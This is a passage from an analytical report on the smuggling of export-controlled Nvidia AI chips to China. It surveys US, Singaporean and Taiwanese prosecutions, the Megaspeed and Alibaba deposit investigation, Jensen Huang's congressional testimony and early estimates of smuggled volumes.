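Company-1 had to look like a firm that could use billions of dollars' worth of servers, but smaller schemes could use less convincing buyers. In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors say, Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a property company called Janford Realtor as the buyer of Nvidia chips. Janford had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. US authorities stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

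A false buyer doesn't always fool the seller. The clearest example is a March 2026 case against Stanley Yi Zheng, New York marketing executive Matthew Kelly, and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the messages that prosecutors put in the court record. The three allegedly began working together in May 2023 and coordinated in a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", where they discussed chip prices in China and how to persuade suppliers that the end users were in Thailand.

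In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order failed because of an unnamed company's compliance controls. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

They were still looking for partners the following March, when Kelly allegedly sent Zheng a draft pitch that mentioned buyers in China. Zheng replied within half an hour: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly said they had already told other people, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Police arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. As of May, the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

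In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The case involved about $390 million in transactions. The servers went on to Malaysia, and the government said it did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. Their final destination matters less for a fraud charge than it would in an American export case, because the alleged crime is deceiving the suppliers.

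### Hiding the destination or hiding the goods

Smugglers can lie about a shipment's destination or its contents. Those who moved chips through Southeast Asia lied mostly about the destination. Sales to most firms there needed no licence until late 2026, so an exporter could describe the goods truthfully and lie only about who would use them. EconoTimes notes that in one Los Angeles case, the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left the United States.

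Greg Lui, who owns a computer reseller near Los Angeles called EarthMade, allegedly used this method on a large scale. US agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice announced charges of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export law and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he bought restricted servers and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore to China, with documents that listed permissible end users.

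Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes one shipment from the indictment. Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had a Los Angeles shipment take them to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later admitted to an official in Malaysia that they had gone on to a buyer based in China. When the case was announced, an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to "the Chinese government". The shipment Kovar describes doesn't establish that, because a buyer based in China could be a state body or a private company.

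In the Texas cases that investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, a group allegedly disguised the chips as other goods. Straw buyers told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. The chips then went to American warehouses, where workers for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced Nvidia's labels with ones bearing the name of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the contents as generic computer parts, so the group did not need a third country to justify the shipments. The complaint says that the group sent or tried to send the chips to mainland China and Hong Kong.

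The buyers or their agents still wanted to check the goods. Benlin Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Yuan helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the chips were going to China. After US officials detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. Gong and Yuan were in custody in December 2025, when prosecutors made the cases public.

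In a related case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping papers. Less than that may have arrived, because the figure includes attempts and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider operation. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

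Some exporters allegedly hid both the destination and the contents of their shipments. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, that they founded shortly after the chips began to need licences. Prosecutors say it made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia and falsely described the chips in its December 2024 shipment. Investigators searched the office in the summer of 2025 and found messages on the pair's phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the exports at tens of millions of dollars.

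All of these shipments predate a rule change that closes off the simplest version of the Southeast Asian route, in which a trader in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could take delivery just by claiming to be the end user. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

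### Following the money

Payments were often harder to disguise than shipments. ALX Solutions never received money from the firms in Singapore and Malaysia that its papers listed as recipients, according to the complaint. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

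Lui's alleged arrangement looked slightly more legitimate because the money came from the country on the shipping papers. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. But both were shipping companies, which normally charge for moving servers and have no reason to buy them.

In the Supermicro case, the declared buyer, Company-1, seems to have paid for its own orders, which would have made it look like any other customer in Supermicro's accounts. This may be one reason the compliance team's questions were about where the servers were and whether Company-1 had room for them. The payments passed through banks in New York, which helps explain why prosecutors in Manhattan have the case.

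### Help from inside

Zheng, Kelly and English are not alleged to have had help from anyone at the supplier, and a compliance check stopped their order. Supermicro's compliance team also became suspicious of Company-1, but the suspects in that case included a board member. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest why a smuggler would value an insider, who can find out what worries the compliance staff and argue with them on the customer's behalf. An insider in sales also has a motive that looks legitimate, which is to sell more servers.

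On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. The nine include Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors described as the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

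The case concerns 130 servers with B300 chips, of which 74 allegedly entered China. At the June 2026 grey-market price of about $1 million per server, those 74 would have been worth about $74 million. The sums in the Supermicro indictment are much larger, but the B300 was among the newest chips Nvidia sold.

### How the size of the cases changed

| Made public | Case | Chips or value | Route | Legal status |
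|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore fraud case | About $390 million in server transactions | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Three men charged with fraud |
| August 2025 | ALX Solutions | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars | US to Singapore and Malaysia, then China | Geng and Yang charged |
| November 2025 | Janford Realtor | 400 A100s shipped; ten H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | US to Thailand and Malaysia, then China | Ho and Li charged |
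| December 2025 | Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts (Hsu) | US to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan charged |
| March 2026 | Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted in three weeks | US to Taiwan and Southeast Asia, then China | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
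| March 2026 | Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both failed | Planned through false buyers in Thailand | Arrested on conspiracy allegations |
| August 2026 | Keelung case, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Sold to Chinese customers by a group in Taiwan | Nine people charged |
| October 2026 | Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | US to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | Charged |

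The cases against some defendants listed as charged may have progressed since. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases and mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not say which cases most of these developments belonged to.

People were attempting very large deals almost from the start of the controls, but prosecutors took until 2026 to bring them to court. English tried to buy $170 million worth of servers in October 2023, only a year after the controls began. Lui's alleged $300 million business, which dates from 2023 and 2024, began well before Hsu's. The American cases in the table seem to grow quickly, from tens of millions of dollars in August 2025 to $160 million that December and $2.5 billion the following March, because the table lists them in the order in which they became public.

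The pace of the largest schemes appears to have increased. EarthMade received $176 million over ten months of 2024, or about $18 million a month. In three weeks in the spring of 2025, $510 million worth of Company-1's servers allegedly went to China. Higher prices for newer chips explain part of the difference, and two schemes are weak evidence of a trend.

Dollar values also don't show how much computing power was involved. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case had about the computing power of 16 servers with eight H100s each. Lui's single shipment to Kuala Lumpur held 27 servers, which at about $280,000 each could well have been H100 servers. If so, that shipment carried more computing power than all the chips the Tampa group is said to have successfully smuggled.

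### Why the cases are not a fair sample

Prosecutors can charge only the people they catch, who probably differ from those they don't. Zheng's group encountered a company that checked its customers, and Nvidia says its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. If careful suppliers produce many of the cases, the court record will overrepresent failed orders and underrepresent successful ones from sellers who asked no questions.

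Because prosecutors must prove intent, the criminal cases probably also make smugglers look more careless than they are. Messages are among the best evidence of what a person knew, and the cases cite many of them. A group that avoided writing things down, or a distributor who took care not to learn where the servers were going, would be much harder to convict.

The six people charged in the ALX, Texas and Lui cases all lived or worked in the United States. Yuan lived in Canada but ran a company in Virginia, where agents arrested him, according to the Department of Justice.

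American agents can reach such people easily, but they have much less chance of arresting a trader who buys servers in Malaysia and sends them to Shenzhen. Chang has stayed out of reach for months even in Taiwan, which is friendly to the United States. The announcement of the Supermicro charges does not name any of the Chinese customers or the executives of Company-1, and it lists no charges against those executives.

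This probably makes routes that begin in the United States look more important than they are. A server can go from Taiwan to Southeast Asia and on to China without entering the United States. A case about such a shipment is more likely to come from Taiwanese or Singaporean prosecutors, who have different laws and priorities. The Keelung indictment and the Singapore fraud case may cover only a small part of what was shipped along those routes.

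The defendants in the American cases are also individuals and small firms. BIS has imposed large penalties on big companies, but the best-known ones concern other technology. Gerut reports that Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for shipping chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and that Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology. No major chip or server maker is a defendant in the smuggling cases above. The manufacturers may have been deceived, as Supermicro says it was, or it may be hard to prove what a large company knew, and the charges alone don't show which explanation is right.

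Charges also lag behind the smuggling, by varying amounts. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who advises companies on such investigations, told Gerut that most cases take years to develop. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants three months after the December inspection, and they charged Geng and Yang within weeks of the last exports in the complaint. Lui's indictment came almost two years after the last payments it cites, and the arrests of Zheng, Kelly and English came nearly two and a half years after the 750-server order. Smuggling may therefore have been widespread in a year with few charges. A burst of charges may reflect an earlier increase in smuggling or the hiring of more investigators. Congress has recently given BIS more money for enforcement, so the number of cases could rise even if smuggling fell.

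A single new case can also show that an estimate of the trade based on prosecutions was far too low. Before March 2026, the largest of the American cases above involved $160 million. The Supermicro indictment then described sales to one customer worth more than the goods in all the other cases combined. No one can know whether another scheme of that size is still undiscovered. Adding up the cases may also overstate the trade, because the headline figures include failed attempts and sales that prosecutors have not shown to have ended in China.

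Sun's and Hsu's pleas establish that people organised the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips on a commercial scale. But the criminal cases can't show what was typical: whether most smuggled chips went through Malaysia, what share travelled in whole servers, or how often an employee of the manufacturer helped.

The criminal cases are poor evidence of how smuggling works now. The American charges concern the A100, H100, H200 and B200, and most of the conduct ended by 2025. Only the Taiwanese case involves the newer B300.

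## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, is the subject of one of the biggest suspected cases of chip diversion. US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China, but nobody has published proof and no criminal charges have been announced. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of what follows comes from journalists who examined customs data, company registers and internal documents. It is unproven, apart from what US departments have confirmed and what Nvidia's chief executive has said under oath.

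Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent chips to China and whether it was really a Chinese company. If it was Chinese, its unlicensed purchases broke the October 2023 rule even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

### From a gaming company to Nvidia's largest Southeast Asian customer

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In 2023, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's chief executive. She is not related to Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

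In November 2023 her company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. McGuire points out that three weeks earlier the Commerce Department had tightened its controls to cover Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Four days after the sale, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. McGuire writes that it had no customers and had never run a data centre.

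The sale looks like a response to the new rule, but that alone would not make it illegal. A genuine sale to a Singaporean could have taken Megaspeed outside the rule, so the important question is who controlled the company afterwards. Reporters had trouble finding Tan. The shell company's address was an accounting firm, whose staff told the Times they did not know how to reach him. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) traced another of his companies to a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of it. Megaspeed's human resources manager told the Times that most of its directors were based in China and most of its clients were Chinese.

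Nvidia's compliance team concluded the opposite, that a company headquartered outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed and that it had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyses trade and corporate records, concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. An absent owner suggests that somebody else was making the decisions but does not show who.

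### Alibaba's deposits

Much of Megaspeed's money seems to have come from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June Apex paid up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Megaspeed's chip imports began within a week, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reading of corporate and customs records.

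A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented computing power. Such deposits are standard for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips and often wait for a guaranteed customer before buying any. Such a deposit would explain how a company with $5.7 million could start spending hundreds of millions six months later.

The deposits then grew much larger. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion in total (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The total includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, so it does not measure completed business (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026).

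Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about $3.45 million per system in each case. The systems use Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. That July, Megaspeed ordered 249 Blackwell systems for $804 million, plus $136 million of extra components. That is about $3.2 million per system, or $3.8 million with the components included. If the systems were similar, Alibaba's deposits would have covered about the full price of the hardware.

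Apex could not legally have bought those chips itself without a licence, because its parent is Chinese. Its deposit covered the full price of the machines, which makes Apex look much like the buyer, but the deposit was refundable, which makes it closer to a loan, and Megaspeed would still own the machines when the agreement ended in March 2028. Reuters also reported that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, so Apex may have had similar arrangements elsewhere.

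Megaspeed does not seem to have had many other customers. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names Alibaba as the primary customer. The three review cloud services for SemiAnalysis and could not get access to any Megaspeed service for testing.

### Buying through Aivres

Megaspeed bought most of its early chips from Aivres, a California server maker. The Times, using Malaysian import records and corporate data, identified Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. Nvidia needed a licence to sell to Inspur but not to Aivres, because the rules did not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, a gap McGuire calls a loophole.

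Because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper, Aivres could ship the servers to Malaysia without a licence from BIS. This allowed Aivres, an affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese company, to equip a data centre for another Chinese company. The shipments were lawful only if Megaspeed's ownership and the servers' destination matched the paperwork.

The records Reuters reviewed list these large orders from Aivres. The chip counts assume eight GPUs per server and 72 per GB300 module, because the module's price is consistent with a full rack.

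| Order | Value | Price per unit | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,700 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | $243,000 | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |

That is about 70,000 chips, or half of Megaspeed's known imports, if Aivres delivered them all.

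Some of the orders closely match Apex's rental agreements. One agreement, for $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules", the same as the number of servers in the largest H200 order. Another, for $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, which is the dense 16-bit speed of a rack of 72 GB300s.

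Megaspeed therefore seems to have ordered specific machines for specific Alibaba contracts. This supports its claim to be a rental business, since a smuggler has no need to promise the same machines to a tenant. The evidence is not conclusive, because contracts can be a cover. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants produced false leases for that purpose.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Megaspeed placed the GB300 order a month later. In November 2025 it imported at least 17,544 GB300s worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg examined (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The July order and the November imports both come to about $44,850 per chip, so the imported chips were probably the ones ordered in July. Nvidia's block evidently did not stop a server maker from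 supplying Megaspeed. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

### The missing 50,000 GPUs

Bloomberg found the gap by comparing customs records with Nvidia's inventory. Records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, imported between Megaspeed's founding and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI allowed for anything from none to all of the remaining 50,000 having gone to China, and the evidence does not justify a much narrower range.

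Timing may explain some of the gap. The import total runs through November 2025, the month the 17,544 GB300s arrived. If Nvidia finished its catalogue before they arrived, those chips account for about a third of the gap, and some 32,500 remain unexplained.

Many of the remaining chips could be in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a Biden-era permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A company rushing to meet that deadline could easily have bought more chips than it had room to run.

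The data-centre leases fit this explanation. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with the Malaysian operator YTL for 96 megawatts of capacity. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, so 50,000 chips would need around 90 megawatts. The match could be a coincidence, and Reuters did not establish whether the deal went ahead. Still, the agreement shows that Megaspeed was at least arranging enough capacity for that many chips.

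Nvidia also gave storage as the reason. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked separate warehouses and that the hardware there had not gone to China. But it would not say how many chips it had counted, and said only that it had identified "substantially" all of the products. A month earlier, it had said its visits confirmed that the GPUs were where they were supposed to be.

When a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, some of the Nvidia hardware was still in boxes, three people familiar with the inspection told the Times. Unopened boxes are also a warning sign, because some companies show inspectors their chips and then ship them elsewhere, which is easier if the servers have not been installed.

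Sites missing from Nvidia's list could explain part of the gap too. According to one record that Reuters reviewed, Megaspeed planned to install 85 racks of GB200s, another Blackwell product, in Bangkok in April 2025. Those racks would hold about 6,100 chips, and Bloomberg's customs data doesn't cover Thailand. If Megaspeed imported the chips through Malaysia and then moved them to Thailand, inspectors who visited only Malaysia and Indonesia would have missed them.

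But Nvidia's list may also have included sites with no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had none of Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

The trade records are less reliable than they appear. The Times, using a different trade database, found nearly $2 billion of shipments to Speedmatrix in the year to June 2025. Even with the $787 million of GB300s that arrived in November, that is about $1.8 billion less than Bloomberg's total, and it is unclear how much of the gap is due to shipments to Indonesia. Customs data could also count a chip twice if Megaspeed moved it from one country to the other.

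There is also a problem with the mix of chips. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. But Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres. If that describes the whole catalogue, about 80,000 of the 86,000 chips were older models, more than Megaspeed imported according to the customs data. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. If the customs data left out some older chips, more than 60,000 Blackwells would be missing, which is more than the 50,000 difference between the two totals.

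Sources also describe the 50,000 chips differently. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg comparing imports with the chips Nvidia catalogued at the sites. Stanciuc describes a shortfall in the number of chips that Nvidia told officials had been sold to Megaspeed through other companies. In the first account Nvidia could not find the chips, while in the second it may not have known that Megaspeed had bought them.

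Smuggling remains a serious possibility, but there is little direct evidence of it. People familiar with the inspection told the Times in October 2025 that US officials had no conclusive evidence but suspected that some of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers that December. The internal records that Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China.

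In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the closest thing to a physical trace in the case (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). One of the firms, Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

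The rack is good evidence that restricted chips reached a site connected to Megaspeed's former chief executive, but weak evidence about the missing 50,000 chips, since it held 72 and was not made by Megaspeed's main known supplier.

Storage and timing could plausibly have explained most of the gap in late 2025. These explanations are less convincing a year later, because Megaspeed has had time to install the chips and Nvidia has had time to count them. McGuire wants investigators to establish with Nvidia and its customers exactly how many chips went to each data centre, and publishing that count would settle most of the argument.

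### What the government did and what it told Nvidia

On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of describing an open investigation. According to their joint statement, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

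The statement announces no charges and refers only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of local law. They detained Alice Huang for questioning in 2025 and later released her. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

On 23 November 2026, Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List: Speedmatrix, Apex, MSFusion, three Megaspeed companies, and Swiftdata, which now owns Megaspeed. The department cited a significant risk that they were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. That is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what findings had led to Apex's listing. The listing changed more for Megaspeed, which had been able to buy AI chips as a Singaporean company, than for Apex, which already needed a licence.

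Alibaba called the addition of Apex "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal means to fight it. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

More than two years passed between the first official suspicions and Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List, and the government and Nvidia now disagree about who should have acted sooner. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, when the company was not yet listed and Commerce had not sent an "is informed" letter requiring a licence (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government said no. A spokesman has since said that Commerce allowed Nvidia to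 keep sending Megaspeed parts and replacements.

The Times's sources, however, said that US officials told Nvidia about their concerns after the September 2024 inspection. Both accounts can be true if the warnings were informal. Nvidia would also have learned from the May 2025 request for sales records that the government was suspicious, whether or not anyone explained why.

A seller who knows that chips are going to China without a licence breaks the rules whether or not BIS has sent it a formal letter, so the lack of a letter helps Nvidia less than its statement implies. What Nvidia's staff heard from officials and saw at the sites therefore matters, even if BIS never put its concerns in writing.

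Politicians from both parties have also challenged the administration. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its national security concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. If the list shows that BIS never sent a letter about Megaspeed, that will support part of Nvidia's account and raise the question of why the agency waited.

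### Jensen Huang's denials and his testimony

Jensen Huang publicly denied at least twice in 2025 that chips were being diverted, in Bloomberg reports dated 17 May and 20 November. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited both in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. By 20 November, Nvidia had been blocking Megaspeed for five months, and prosecutors had charged the owners of ALX Solutions in August. The Justice Department announced the Janford Realtor arrests that same day.

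Nvidia's other public comments in this period also omitted a great deal. In October 2025 it told the Times that a visit that week had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud". It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. One obvious reason is that Nvidia had been refusing to sell to it since June.

On 1 December 2026, Huang spent about 11 hours answering questions from two House committees behind closed doors. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day, according to Meeks, he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. The Republican majority's summary lists what he did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and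 why it stopped selling. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) describes him as mostly answering "I do not recall" or "I don't know".

Two days later, he testified in the Senate that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because the company had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors see certain boxes at its data centres, Mollman reported. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had earlier told a White House official that Nvidia ended the relationship because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with their call. Publicity is an unlikely reason for a decision made in June 2025, since the Times still described both her and Megaspeed as little known that October.

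Huang acknowledged in the Senate that smuggling happens. When Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied that his earlier statements were not a lie, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. That defence covers only Megaspeed, whereas in 2025 he had denied that there was evidence of diversion by anyone. It is also hard to see why he remained confident in a customer that, by his own account, seemed to be hiding boxes from Nvidia's inspectors.

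Huang also said that he did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling and that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records, CBS News reported. But Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records 19 months earlier. He may have meant requests made to him personally, and a chief executive might not hear about every government inquiry. If Nvidia's compliance system was working, though, he would surely have been told about an inquiry into the company's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

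Huang also had a conflict of interest. He testified that he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, a period that includes Megaspeed's largest purchases and Nvidia's decision to block it. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, according to press reports. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Huang said that he never gave her confidential information and had no indication of such links. The relationship is a good reason for someone other than Huang to review how Nvidia approved Megaspeed, though none of this shows that Nvidia sold her company more chips because of it. Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation.

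Warren also said the president had given an assurance that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by anyone. She asked how that fitted with Huang's answers, which suggested that law enforcement might never have questioned Nvidia. The lack of evidence would be much more meaningful if investigators had looked thoroughly.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

A smuggling case would need evidence that particular chips went from Megaspeed to China, such as serial numbers from a Chinese data centre that match chips Megaspeed imported. The gap of 50,000 gives investigators a reason to look for that evidence, but would not be enough in court without it.

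Prosecutors could bring a case based on ownership without finding the missing chips. They would have to show that Megaspeed still had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China after the November 2023 sale. If they could, the violation would cover the chips still running in Malaysia as well as any that left. The absent owner and the directors based in China would support the claim, but documents showing who gave the orders would be much stronger evidence.

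Alibaba's deposits could support a third argument, that Megaspeed acquired the hardware on Alibaba's behalf. The Times reported that serving Chinese customers remotely from Southeast Asia was not necessarily illegal at the time, but could be if a company did so on behalf of a Chinese one. The terms of the Apex agreements would matter to this argument, especially who chose the hardware, who controlled it and who bore the loss if the business failed.

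Even if Megaspeed were proven to be a Chinese front, Nvidia would be criminally liable only if its staff knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, and sold the chips anyway. Nvidia's strongest evidence in its defense is that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which the government has confirmed. Prosecutors would be more interested in the nine months between the inspection that found unopened boxes and when Nvidia stopped selling.

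## How many smuggled chips reached China

Nobody has counted the restricted chips smuggled into China, so every published total is an estimate with a wide margin of error. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch considers it 90% likely that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimates extrapolate from criminal charges, press reports and sellers' claims, most of them unproven, and depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling remains undiscovered. A total in the hundreds of thousands is still more plausible than a few thousand or several million.

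### The 2023 forecasts

A year after the controls began, there was little smuggling to study, so researchers estimated how much there could be. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips would reach the country that year. Their median forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They assumed that people with ties to the Chinese state, or its tacit approval, would try to smuggle on a large scale and that the United States would add no new countermeasures.

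One forecast for 2025 considered two smuggling methods. Smugglers could set up many shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors, which might yield 1,500 chips that year. Or they could set up a few working cloud companies, order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send most of the chips on to China, which might yield 14,000. The overall forecast fell between the two, partly because the forecasters sensed that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks from a distance. CNAS, drawing on this work, expected thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year.

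Both forecasts now look much too low. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times what Grunewald and Aird expected and above the top of their 95% interval. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the $510 million worth of Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of 2025 held about 16,000 chips, three times the forecast for the whole year. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of being very similar to the bulk-buying cloud company. The top of the researchers' range was about a thousand times the bottom, and the true number probably still fell outside it, which is a reason to be wary of the narrower ranges in later estimates.

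### The estimate for 2024

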